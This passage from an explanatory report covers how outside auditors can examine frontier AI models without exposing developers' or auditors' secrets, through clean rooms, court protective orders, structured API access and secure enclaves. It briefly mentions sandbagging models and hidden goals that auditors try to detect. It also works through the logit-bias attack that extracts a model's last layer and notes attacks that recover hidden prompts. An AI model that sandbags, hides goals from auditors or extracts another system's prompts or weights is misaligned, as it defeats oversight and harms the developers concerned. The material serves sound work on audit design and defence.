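3. A second team, which has never seen the original, builds a new product from the specification.

Copyright covers the code a programmer writes but not what the code does, so the new product is lawful if the second team wrote it independently.

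Clean-room work can also serve as evidence. Intel accused the chipmaker NEC of copying its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. NEC had not kept its own engineers away from Intel's code. For the trial, it hired a contractor to write microcode from a specification alone, and parts of his code also resembled Intel's. The judge concluded that some similarities were unavoidable in a compatible chip, and in 1989 he ruled for NEC.

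Clean-room design protects the copier, not the owner of the original. Phoenix's specification contained none of IBM's code, but it did contain everything a rival needed, and soon many companies were selling compatible computers. An AI developer fears that kind of specification, so an audit has to reveal much less.

The record-keeping is more useful to auditors. If a developer accuses an auditing firm of passing its methods to another developer, the firm could use its records to show that nobody on the second audit had seen the first developer's secrets.

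### Sharing prices before a merger

Two competitors planning to merge want to know how much merging would save them. The answer may depend on both companies' prices and contracts, but competition law restricts them from sharing such details because they remain rivals until the deal closes, and it may fall through. They therefore appoint a clean team, often outside consultants, to study both companies' figures and report only aggregates. Lawyers check each report before the companies see it. If the deal collapses, any employees on the team usually have to stay out of pricing and sales jobs for a time.

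Aggregates can still leak. If the team reports that a rival's five products cost $100 on average, and later that four of them cost $95 on average, anyone can work out the price of the fifth:

5 × 100 − 4 × 95 = $120

The lawyers therefore have to check each report against all the earlier ones. An audit that produces several reports over months needs the same check.

Merger teams have two advantages over AI auditors. First, they mostly add up figures by familiar methods, while there is no agreed method for detecting a hidden goal in a model. Second, if the deal goes through, the buyer will soon see the real figures, so a company that gave the team false ones would probably be found out, whereas no similar disclosure follows an AI audit.

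### Reading source code in a locked room

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. If the evidence is secret, a judge can issue a protective order limiting who may see it and what they may do with it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) applies to lawsuits by John Grisham, George R.R. Martin and other authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. Despite the word "proposed", Magistrate Judge Ona Wang issued it on 19 March 2025. Its strictest rules are for source code:

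| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Computer | It has no network connection and stands in the owner's offices, its lawyers' offices or another agreed place |
| People | The other side's outside lawyers and up to three outside experts, who bring no phones or other devices |
| Notice | At least five business days, with the names of those attending |
| Notes | Typed on a separate computer, without copying any line of code |
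| Monitoring | The owner may watch from outside the room, only to prevent copying |
| Printing | A reasonable number of pages, with no more than 50 consecutive pages of code |
| Use | Only for the lawsuit |
| Afterwards | Return or destroy the material within 60 days of the end of the case, and certify this in writing |

The monitoring rule lets the owner make sure that nobody is copying the code, but gives it no right to study what the experts are looking for. The owner might still learn something about that from the software they ask it to install, which they must supply seven days ahead.

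These rules suit material that people can read in a room. An auditor learns about a model mostly by running it and sometimes by retraining it, so an audit would need a much more powerful offline computer. Limits on printing would not matter for weights, which are useless on paper.

The order also requires the authors' lawyers to confirm, before showing an expert the code, that the expert has never worked or consulted for a direct competitor of the owner and is not expected to. Direct competitors include any company that develops AI products for sale or public use. An expert who fails this test may still see the code if the owner receives an explanation and does not go to court within ten days.

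Few experienced AI auditors would pass, because they learn the work by examining models from several developers. A temporary exclusion, like the one in the PepsiCo case, would suit an audit better.

Anyone who wilfully breaks the order risks punishment for contempt of court, which can mean fines or jail.

### Inspecting training data

The order left training data to a separate agreement. Authors suing OpenAI in California had already negotiated one in September 2024, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). Their lawyers and experts could examine the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They had to show identification and sign a visitors' log and a confidentiality agreement, and they could not copy the data into their notes. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports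 that a magistrate judge adopted these terms.

Courts sometimes make developers hand over their data. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes an order requiring an AI developer to produce a training dataset. The court told the parties to write a security plan and file it under seal.

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI over the use of their articles. According to the publishers' court filing (News Plaintiffs, 2026), OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no efficient tools for searching its training data. It offered the publishers a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco with laptops on which their own experts could look for their articles. The publishers complain of repeated trips across the country and dozens of emails and calls about how to work there.

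According to 9to5Mac, the plaintiffs' lawyers said that OpenAI's engineers erased the search data on one of two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that November. The lawyers said they and their experts had by then spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI disputes this account in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. It says the Times had asked for a change to the machine, and that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times was wrongly using for storage. OpenAI says no data was lost and the Times only had to repeat its searches.

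Whichever account is correct, the publishers had stored their work on a machine their opponent controlled. An auditor could guard against this by depositing an encrypted copy of its work with a neutral third party every evening.

### The fight over chat logs

The publishers also wanted ChatGPT's logs, to see how often it reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted. That duty ended on 26 September, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025).

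In July 2025 the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million with private information removed, and the publishers accepted but reserved the right to ask for more, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI then wanted to search the 20 million logs itself and hand over only the chats it found relevant. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

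In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She made OpenAI's witness, Vincent Monaco, testify again after finding that he "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" to do so, as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows these lawsuits.

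The publishers say his second appearance, in April, showed that OpenAI could always search its training data and logs, and had done so before any of them sued. In July they asked the court to punish OpenAI for hiding this for two years. They also accuse it of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, swapping millions of the logs they had requested for others, and redacting the sample until it was unusable.

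OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the sanctions motion. At the start of November, both sides were also waiting to hear whether the court would decide the main copyright dispute without a trial, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

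The Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). That figure covers much more than inspections, but no small non-profit auditor could afford litigation on this scale.

Although the publishers' allegations are unproven, an auditor should check a developer's account of its own tools before agreeing to any terms, because that account can determine what access seems practical. The auditor could ask the engineers who work with the data how they search it.

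### A filter that lets only numbers through

One proposal in the same litigation would have answered a question without showing the publishers a single chat. Wang had raised the possibility that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might delete their chats afterwards. If they did, the logs OpenAI normally kept would understate the problem. She told OpenAI to draft an order for testing this, and the result, *Proposed Order Re: Conversation Data Sampling* (2025), sets out these steps:

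1. OpenAI draws 5 million log entries at random from one month of US use, including entries that users had deleted.
2. It draws another 5 million, leaving out deleted and temporary chats.
3. It searches both samples for the publishers' names, their web addresses and the word "paywall".
4. It gives the publishers' outside lawyers two tables showing how often each term appears.

The copy on the docket is unsigned, but it is a good model of a filter and of how one can go wrong. Suppose a term appears in one in 10,000 of the entries that users kept, so the second sample has about 500 hits. Suppose also that users deleted a tenth of all entries, and that the term was twice as common in those. The first sample, which includes deleted entries, would then have about 550 hits. The standard deviation of the gap between the counts is √(500 + 550), or about 32, so a gap of 50 could easily arise by chance.

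The test could therefore miss a doubling of the hit rate. Comparing 5 million deleted entries directly with 5 million kept ones would give about 1,000 hits against 500, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Anyone who relies on filtered results needs a say in how the test is designed.

The publishers would also have had to trust OpenAI to draw the samples and run the searches honestly. In an audit, people outside the developer should do both.

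### The Huawei centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre is the closest precedent for a permanent audit. Huawei opened it in 2010 under an agreement with the British government, which was concerned about a Chinese company's equipment in the country's phone networks. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes it as a facility in Banbury, Oxfordshire, belonging to Huawei's British subsidiary. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and searched the company's products for weaknesses.

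The oversight board began work in 2014. A senior British cyber security official chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecoms industry. Accountants checked each year that the centre operated independently of Huawei.

Huawei paid for the inspections but did not control what the board published, and the board's reports were harsh. In 2019 the board identified "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security, though it did not attribute them to Chinese state interference (Skadden, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei*, 2019). The next report discussed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use. The board also said it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its plan to fix the underlying problems (Converge Digest, *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*).

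The centre's most basic difficulty was proving that it had inspected the right program. Engineers write source code, but phone networks run a binary, a machine-readable version built from that code. If the binary came from different code, the inspection would be worthless. Inspectors can build a binary from the inspected code and compare it with the one in the network, but a mismatch doesn't prove that the code was different. Two builds from identical code can differ, for instance because the build process inserts the date or because someone used another version of a tool.

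The board therefore wanted Huawei to adopt repeatable builds, which give the same binary every time, so that the centre could "routinely show equivalence" between the inspected code and the installed program (quoted in Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*). The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported considerable progress on this during 2020, ten years after the centre opened, but no overall improvement that year towards the engineering quality Britain expected.

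By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027. It acted mainly because new US sanctions would force Huawei to use unfamiliar chips, which British officials did not think they could vouch for. The centre had found faults for years, but it could not make Huawei fix them.

AI auditors avoid part of the build problem because the weights they test can run directly in the product. They can compare fingerprints of the tested and deployed files to check that they match. The problem returns if an auditor reads the training data and wants to know whether it produced those weights. Retraining the whole model would cost too much, but the auditor could start from a copy the developer saved partway through training, rerun a short stretch, and check whether the result comes close to the next saved copy.

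### Dividing an audit between two teams

An audit of a frontier model could combine these practices by separating the people who investigate from the people who write the verdict.

| Group | What it sees | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Inside team | The weights, training data, logs and staff, all on the developer's premises | Its findings and a description of its methods |
| Filter, an independent lawyer and an engineer | The findings, and a list of secrets agreed before the audit | Everything that would not reveal a secret on the list, with each cut marked |
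| Outside team | The filtered findings and the number and type of cuts | The verdict and the reasons for it |

Brundage and colleagues suggest that certain auditors could see sensitive information on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, and that an AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. That system could do some of the filtering, but someone would have to check that its summaries did not leave out bad news.

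To answer the insurer's question about a hidden goal, the outside team would first write down what evidence would count for and against one. It would also give the inside team some openly available models to examine alongside the developer's model. A few of the open models would have planted goals, but the outside team wouldn't say which.

The outside team could then measure how reliable the investigators were. Suppose they caught 8 of 10 planted goals and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 innocent models. If the insurer had thought there was a 5% chance that the developer's model had a hidden goal, and the inside team found none, the chance would fall to

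(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

Planted goals are an imperfect substitute for real ones, and testing ten models of each kind gives only rough error rates, but the insurer would have an estimate to debate.

Limiting how much information passes through the filter protects some secrets better than others. Twenty yes-or-no answers carry at most 20 bits, far too little to reconstruct the weights, but a single answer could confirm that the developer had trained its model on a rival's outputs. The filter therefore has to check what each answer reveals as well as its length.

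### Where the division breaks down

The inside team cannot unlearn what it has seen, so it would need a break between audits of competing developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend similar cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. An auditing firm could avoid the breaks by permanently assigning each inside team to one developer, just as the Huawei centre's staff were assigned to Huawei. That would keep secrets from spreading, but the team might grow too close to the developer.

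The developer could also abuse the filter by listing so many secrets that unfavorable findings are cut along with them. A neutral checker could review a random sample of the cuts. If 20 of 200 cuts were unjustified, a sample of 10 would miss all of them about a third of the time, but a sample of 30 would do so only about 3% of the time. The checker would have to see the original text, so one more person would know the secrets.

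Even an honest filter can pass on only what the inside team wrote down. When the UK AI Security Institute tested auditors on sandbagging models, the auditors' probes gave a correct warning, but the auditors did not trust it. If they had been an inside team, they might have left the warning out of their findings, and the outside team would not have known to ask about it. The outside team should therefore receive the results of every planned test, including those the inside team thought unimportant.

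A court's power to punish is the hardest part for an auditor to replicate. Judge Wang could order OpenAI to produce logs and make its witness testify again. The publishers now want the court to find that the logs would have shown ChatGPT reproducing their work on a large scale, and to bind the jury to that finding. An auditor can also count a refusal against a developer, but the developer is free to ignore the auditor's conclusion or hire someone else.

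A contract could give an audit some of the force of a court order. The developer could deposit money that it would lose if an arbitrator found it had destroyed evidence or misled the auditors. An insurer could make honest cooperation a condition of cover. Neither would help if nobody discovered the deception. If the publishers are right, OpenAI concealed its search tools for two years, through at least 14 motions and 11 hearings. An auditor with three weeks and no judge would probably learn of such tools only from an employee, so the contract should let the inside team question staff in private.

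## How well does structured access work when the developer keeps the model on its own servers?

An auditor usually sends questions over the internet to an AI model on the developer's servers, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Auditors seldom work in locked rooms like the ones in the OpenAI lawsuits. Questions and answers pass through an application programming interface (API), the connection that customers' software also uses. The developer decides what the API offers and keeps the weights on its own computers.

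### Using a model without holding a copy

The name for this arrangement comes from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), which points out that a model is both information and a tool. Its weights are information in a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on. On a suitable computer, the same file becomes a tool for writing essays or sorting social media posts. A developer can let people use the tool while keeping the file, much as a keycard lets a visitor into certain rooms of a building.

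This removes much of Arrow's problem, because the auditor can test-drive the model and the developer still has the only copy afterwards.

Disclosing only part of the information works badly by comparison. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often gave offensive answers, so they published the model without the final code it needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. Shevlane concludes that no partial disclosure would have allowed the good uses while preventing the bad ones.

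A model can also leak when a developer sends it only to people it trusts. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study for the British think tank RUSI, gives this as an example of accidental exposure. Meta could not recall the copies, but it could have closed the researchers' accounts if they had used the model on its servers.

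Shevlane worried mainly about customers who might misuse a model. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which only approved users could use. But he also suggested that academics could study the internals of a private model remotely, and later writers developed this idea into an auditing method.

### What an auditor needs beyond a customer's account

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed twelve AI researchers about the access their work required. Many tests of behaviour required only a way for a program to send questions in bulk and receive the answers. But some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get deep enough access to the most capable models. Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API" that would give each trusted project only the access it needed.

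An ordinary account makes a poor instrument for an audit. Charnock and colleagues point out that filters can hide what a model is able to do, and that limits on queries may leave an auditor with too few answers for reliable statistics. A developer can add several things to the interface:

| Addition | What the auditor gains | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Higher query limits | Enough answers to measure rare behaviour | More material for imitating the model |
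| Versions without safety training or filters | A view of what the model can really do, for instance in a cyberattack | A tool that a malicious auditor could use for an attack |
| Visible reasoning | Signs that the model refused or held back on a task it could do | Worked solutions that a rival could use as training data |
| Next-word probabilities | More precise results from fewer queries | Details of the model's design |
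| Fine-tuning (further training on the auditor's examples) | Abilities that ordinary questions do not bring out | Ways of stripping out the model's safeguards |
| Older versions and smaller relatives of the model | Repeatable tests, and a chance to see when a behaviour first appeared | Clues to how the developer improved the model |

Auditors can need far fewer queries if the interface shows the probabilities of the model's possible answers. Suppose a model gives a harmful one-word answer to a question 2% of the time. An auditor who sees only answers has to ask the question about 1,000 times to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. With the probabilities, the auditor can read the rate off a single query.

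Auditors can also fine-tune a model on the developer's servers by supplying the examples, without receiving the new weights. In the UK AI Security Institute's game, the best way to expose a sandbagging model was to train it on one correct answer, and a good interface could let auditors do that.

Bucknall and Trager left the model's internals out of their recommended interface because the information was sensitive and the methods for using it were immature. Their interviewees disagreed about whether an interface could ever safely offer tests that use the internals. One thought it could return a map of where in the model something happens without revealing the underlying numbers. Another replied that even a map would reveal how many parts the model has and how big they are. Bucknall and Trager also warn that anyone with comprehensive access to activations can approximate the weights, so a developer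 that wants to keep its weights secret has to limit access to activations too.

A developer's own staff will probably have more access to a model than any interface gives outside auditors. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post, calls this difference the "model access gap" and predicts that it will grow. If it does, auditors may have to examine new models with outdated tools.

### Sending the auditor's code to the model

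An auditor can also send a program to the developer, to run next to the model. OpenMined, a non-profit led by Andrew Trask, has proposed a version of this for both models and training data. As Bucknall and Trager and, later, Bucknall and colleagues describe the approach, it works roughly like this:

1. The developer supplies a mock-up, which has the same format as the real model or dataset but none of the secret content.
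2. The auditor writes a test and tries it out on the mock-up.
3. The developer reads the code and decides whether to approve it.
4. The approved code runs on the real system, and the auditor receives the result.

Suppose the insurer's auditor suspects that a developer trained its model on transcripts of earlier safety tests. The auditor could write a program that searches the training data for passages from those transcripts and returns only a count. The auditor would then learn whether the training data contained those passages without reading any of the data.

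But the developer would have read the program first and would know which passages the auditor was looking for, so a dishonest developer could remove them before running the search. Approval also takes time. If each program waits two working days, an audit of 20 working days has room for ten rounds, which is not many when each test depends on the last result. The developer also has the difficult job of checking that a result that looks like an average doesn't have a piece of the weights hidden in its digits.

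The method therefore suits questions that an auditor can answer with a few programs and does not mind revealing. It is poorly suited to searching for a hidden goal, which takes more programs and involves questions the auditor would rather keep private.

### Working out part of a model from its answers

An outsider can learn exact facts about a model's internals even without running code on the developer's servers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models through the public interface for less than $20.

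A language model picks its next word by giving a score to every word in its vocabulary. (Strictly, the vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) It calculates the scores from its final activations:

*z* = *Wg*

Here *g* is a list of *h* activations, where *h* is the model's width. *W* is the last layer, a table of weights with *h* columns and one row for each word, and *z* is the list of scores. A further step turns the scores into probabilities.

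The vocabulary is much larger than the width. One version of LLaMA has 32,000 words and a width of 4,096, so all 32,000 scores depend on only 4,096 numbers. Most of the scores are therefore redundant, and this redundancy reveals the width.

Take a tiny model with five words and a width of two. Two prompts produce these scores:

(1, 0, 2, 1, 3) and (0, 1, 1, −1, 2)

The scores for any other prompt must be a mixture of these two lists. A third prompt might produce (2, 1, 5, 1, 8), which is twice the first list plus the second. If every new list is a mixture of the same two, an attacker can conclude that the width is two. With a real model, the attacker collects lists until new ones are just mixtures of those already collected. For Pythia-1.4B, an openly available model, that happened at 2,048 lists, which is its true width. The lists also reveal *W*, but with its columns mixed together in an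 unknown way.

OpenAI's interface didn't show the scores, but it showed enough to calculate them. It gave the logarithms of the probabilities of the five likeliest words. It also had a feature called logit bias, with which users could raise or lower the score of any word, for example to keep a certain word out of the answer. An attacker could add a large amount *B* to the score of word *i*, which pushed it into the top five, and compare it with *R*, the word that was likeliest to begin with. If *y* stands for the reported logarithms, the true gap between the two scores is

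*z*(*R*) − *z*(*i*) = *y*(*R*) − *y*(*i*) + *B*

Each query had room for four words alongside *R*. For a model with a width of 1,024 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the attacker would need about 1,024 × 50,000 / 4, or 13 million, queries. Each query was very short and cost almost nothing.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
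| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | About $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | About $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI permitted the experiment and confirmed the widths. Carlini and colleagues did not extract the last layers of the two larger models, and they withheld those models' widths at OpenAI's request.

The thief gets only a small part of the model this way. In the LLaMA example, the last layer has about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), or 2% of the model's roughly 7 billion. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it and no immediate practical use for the layer they had. The attack mattered because it showed that someone could extract exact weights from a commercial model.

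### Closing the leak

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. A developer can forbid queries that combine logit bias with probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. It can also replace logit bias with a list of banned words, or add random noise to the scores, though noise makes the interface less useful to honest users.

Later work shows that the leak is hard to close completely. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) notes that OpenAI's interface still let users apply logit bias and see the probability of the most likely word. A user could gradually raise another word's score until the model chose it, then calculate that word's probability from the size of the increase. The paper's attack uses these probabilities to reconstruct a hidden prompt, such as a developer's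 standing instructions to its model.

According to *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026), commercial interfaces now typically show probabilities for only the most likely words, such as the top 5 or 20. Hiding all the probabilities may not prevent extraction either. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) used an interface that let users adjust words' scores (logit bias) but showed only the chosen words. They still extracted the last layer of a small model, again with its columns mixed together. They also found that rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic leak information about the scores that exact arithmetic would have hidden.

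These attacks rely on logit bias, which most auditors could do without. Carlini and colleagues' attack also needs at least as many scores per prompt as the model's width, which is in the thousands. An auditor who wants to know whether a model nearly gave a dangerous answer may need only the top 20. A developer could therefore offer auditors useful probabilities at little risk, provided it considers what its features reveal in combination. For example, an auditor who could see both the full list of scores and the final activations would have *z* and *g* in the equation above, and could solve for *W* exactly, with no mixing.

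Bucknall and colleagues think a thorough legal agreement could deal with this risk in an audit. That seems reasonable, because an attack takes a very large number of odd-looking queries and the developer knows who the auditor is, which makes the auditor easier to hold to a contract than an anonymous customer.

### Copying what a model can do

A rival may not need the exact weights if it can train its own model to give similar answers. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. This requires only ordinary questions and answers, so any customer can collect the training data.

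*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) describes distillation through interfaces as one of the main ways to copy a model's functions. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) gives an early demonstration with commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search engines. The researchers cheaply trained small models to imitate those of OpenAI and Cohere, and combined the two companies' models in a single copy.

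In the best-known accusation, OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used large-scale automated querying to distil its frontier models. Hurel and colleagues describe this as an allegation of interface abuse rather than of breaking in. They still class distillation as a form of model theft that needs only black-box access.

Hiding the model's probabilities may not prevent others from copying its skills. A copy that matches the original's probabilities more closely is not necessarily better at the task, so *Identified-Set Geometry* measures the copying of skills separately from the recovery of probabilities.

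Once a model is on sale, an auditor adds little to this danger, since a rival can buy answers as a customer. Before release, however, the auditor may hold the only outside collection of the model's answers, perhaps including reasoning that customers will never see. A developer has good reason to insist that the auditor store those transcripts securely, delete them on an agreed date and never train a model on them.

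Developers can also watch for distillation, but *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that they cannot detect it from single queries, because each one may look normal and the suspicious pattern appears only across many. The developer therefore has to keep and study a user's traffic, which an auditor with secret tests would not want.

### What the developer learns about the auditor

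Structured access protects the developer's secrets much better than the auditor's. Bucknall and colleagues' definition of mutual privacy helps to show why. With *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator, the problem is mutual if each side's secrets, *P*, include something that the other side needs, *R*:

*P*(*M*) ∩ *R*(*E*) ≠ ∅ and *P*(*E*) ∩ *R*(*M*) ≠ ∅

Some typical members of the two overlaps are:

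| Secret | Why one side hides it | Why the other side needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer paid for it, or fears lawsuits over it | The auditor wants to know whether the model can reason about a problem or has seen the answer before |
| Model version | The developer may want one version for tests and another for customers | The auditor has to know which model its results apply to |
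| Test questions | The auditor fears that they will end up in training data, or that they would help an attacker | The developer wants to check that the auditor is staying within agreed limits |

GPT-4 provides an example for the first row. It impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. Bucknall and colleagues remark that the drawing is less impressive given that GPT-4's training data may have contained many animals drawn in TikZ.

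The definition also includes *I*(*M*), the set of everything the owner knows. The auditor's secrets are safe only if none of them is in that set:

*P*(*E*) ∩ *I*(*M*) = ∅

When the developer runs the model, each test question reaches its servers as soon as the auditor sends it. The questions can stay secret from the developer only if it chooses not to look at them.

Some developers promise certain customers "zero data retention", meaning they won't keep what those customers send. Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether auditors get this option, or whether anyone could verify that a developer kept the promise. The makers of ARC-AGI acted as if nobody could verify it when they withheld their fully private questions from o3. They accept that even their semi-private set "suffers from a risk of leakage", because it has been sent through commercial interfaces.

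An auditor can check for a leak if it has held some questions back. Suppose a model gets 90% of 500 old questions right but only 80% of 500 new ones that are equally hard. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance, so the developer has probably trained on the old questions, deliberately or not. In a test of dangerous abilities, where a low score benefits the developer, the auditor should also look for a gap in the other direction. After this check, the new questions have passed through the developer's servers too, so the auditor needs another set for next time.

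Knowing how a test works can help a cheat as much as knowing the questions. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests using clues that precisely tracked the official procedure. Bucknall and colleagues suspect that the company could not have written such software if it had known less about the procedure. An AI developer that knows how an auditor calculates scores has similar opportunities to cheat. If the auditor measures only the share of dangerous requests that a filter catches, the developer can score 100% with a filter that blocks every request.

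### Which model is answering?

A developer that hosts its own model can cheat by connecting the auditor's account to a different model, or by changing the model between the audit and the release. Neither method requires software that recognises tests.

The auditor would find this hard to notice. A model can give different answers to the same question, so different replies prove little. Developers also have innocent reasons to change a model, its filters or its standing instructions. An auditor who sees only the answers has little other evidence. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, probes that used only yes-or-no answers detected swapped replies no better than chance.

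After the release, the auditor could open an ordinary account under another name and compare the public model with the one it tested. This works for large differences, but small ones take many requests to detect. If the audited model refused 99% of dangerous requests and the public one refuses 97%, the auditor would need to send about 760 requests to each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The developer might well close an anonymous account that sent hundreds of dangerous requests. The auditor would also lose its safe harbour, the agreement that lets auditors break the normal terms of use without fear of punishment. The contract should therefore allow a specified number of covert checks.

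Even if the answers matched perfectly, the comparison would come too late for anyone who had to decide before the release. Secure hardware that certifies which model is running could solve more of the problem than any comparison of answers.

### When rivals test each other

Competitors have more to gain from a developer's secrets than any other auditor, but they are among the few with enough skill to find hidden faults. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on models the other had already released, and they published their findings that August.

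In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed testing each other's models under a binding contract, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. A Chinese summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, says the proposed terms gave each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Both companies would have promised not to keep the other's data from the tests.

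*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors that relies on a podcast, reports that the two companies reached the contract stage and then gave up for unknown reasons. Ehsan suspects that secrecy and legal liability were to blame. A tester learns where a rival's model fails and can collect its answers for distillation. If a company releases a model despite a rival's written warning, the warning could be powerful evidence against it in court. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said the liability "would be enormous".

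Secrecy doesn't explain much under these terms. Each company could already buy access to the other's released models, and the contract would have let it see little more. The testers had more to lose, because each company would have sent its own safety tests to its closest competitor's servers, protected only by a promise it couldn't check. The liability argument is stronger, but it applies to a warning from any competent auditor. An insurer would welcome such a warning and might charge more to insure a model whose developer had avoided getting one.

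Reciprocity could also make the verdicts less reliable. Each company might go easy on its rival to avoid a harsh report in return, or exaggerate its rival's faults to win customers. A third party could reduce both temptations by choosing the tests and publishing all the results. But the insurer would still have to wait until a model was on sale, because the proposed contract excluded unreleased models.

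### Should the developer see the tests?

Some people think auditors should be less secretive. Their strongest evidence comes from an early audit of an Anthropic model by ARC, the organisation now called METR. After reading the final report, Anthropic's staff concluded that they could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its methods. A developer knows its own model best, so it may see at once that a test failed because of a badly worded prompt or the wrong settings. An auditor who misses this will report that the model is safer than it is.

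Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often have the most relevant expertise. They would still rather give auditors more information about the model than give developers more information about the tests, even if auditors then spend time rediscovering what developers already know. They think the auditors' independence may be worth the extra time.

They also consider the argument that the public should see how auditors work, because secret tests can be bad. They find this compelling, but suggest that an accreditation body could check an auditor's quality without publishing the auditor's questions. Auditors could also be more open about harmless subjects than about, say, cyberattacks.

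An auditor can resolve much of the disagreement by testing in two rounds. In the first, it uses secret tests and records the results, so the developer's later help cannot affect them. It then shows the developer some of those tests, asks how to improve them, and runs them again alongside new questions the developer has not seen. The auditor should publish both sets of results so that, if the model looks much more dangerous in the second round, readers can see how much the auditor missed on its own.

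## Can secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs let an auditor test a model without holding it?

An auditor who tests a model on the developer's servers reveals the test questions and has to trust the developer about which model is answering. A secure enclave, a part of a processor that keeps data and code hidden even from the machine's operator, could solve both problems. The developer puts its weights inside, the auditor puts its questions inside, and neither can read what the other supplied. The enclave replaces the neutral party that Bucknall and colleagues suggested.

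### How an enclave audit works

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that Google and several partners have tried on a commercial model. It relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip also creates a temporary key to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. Someone who removed the memory and read it would find only scrambled data.

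An audit then goes roughly like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a test, and one of them rents a computer with an enclave from a cloud company. Whoever rents it can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. The enclave starts, and the chip signs a fingerprint of all the software running inside. This signed statement is the attestation.
3. Each side compares the attestation with the software it expected, and sends nothing if they differ.
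4. The developer sends its encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The auditor sends its encrypted questions and any code for scoring the answers.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The tests run, and the agreed results go to whoever is due to receive them.
7. The enclave shuts down and its keys disappear, so nobody can recover the weights or questions from it.

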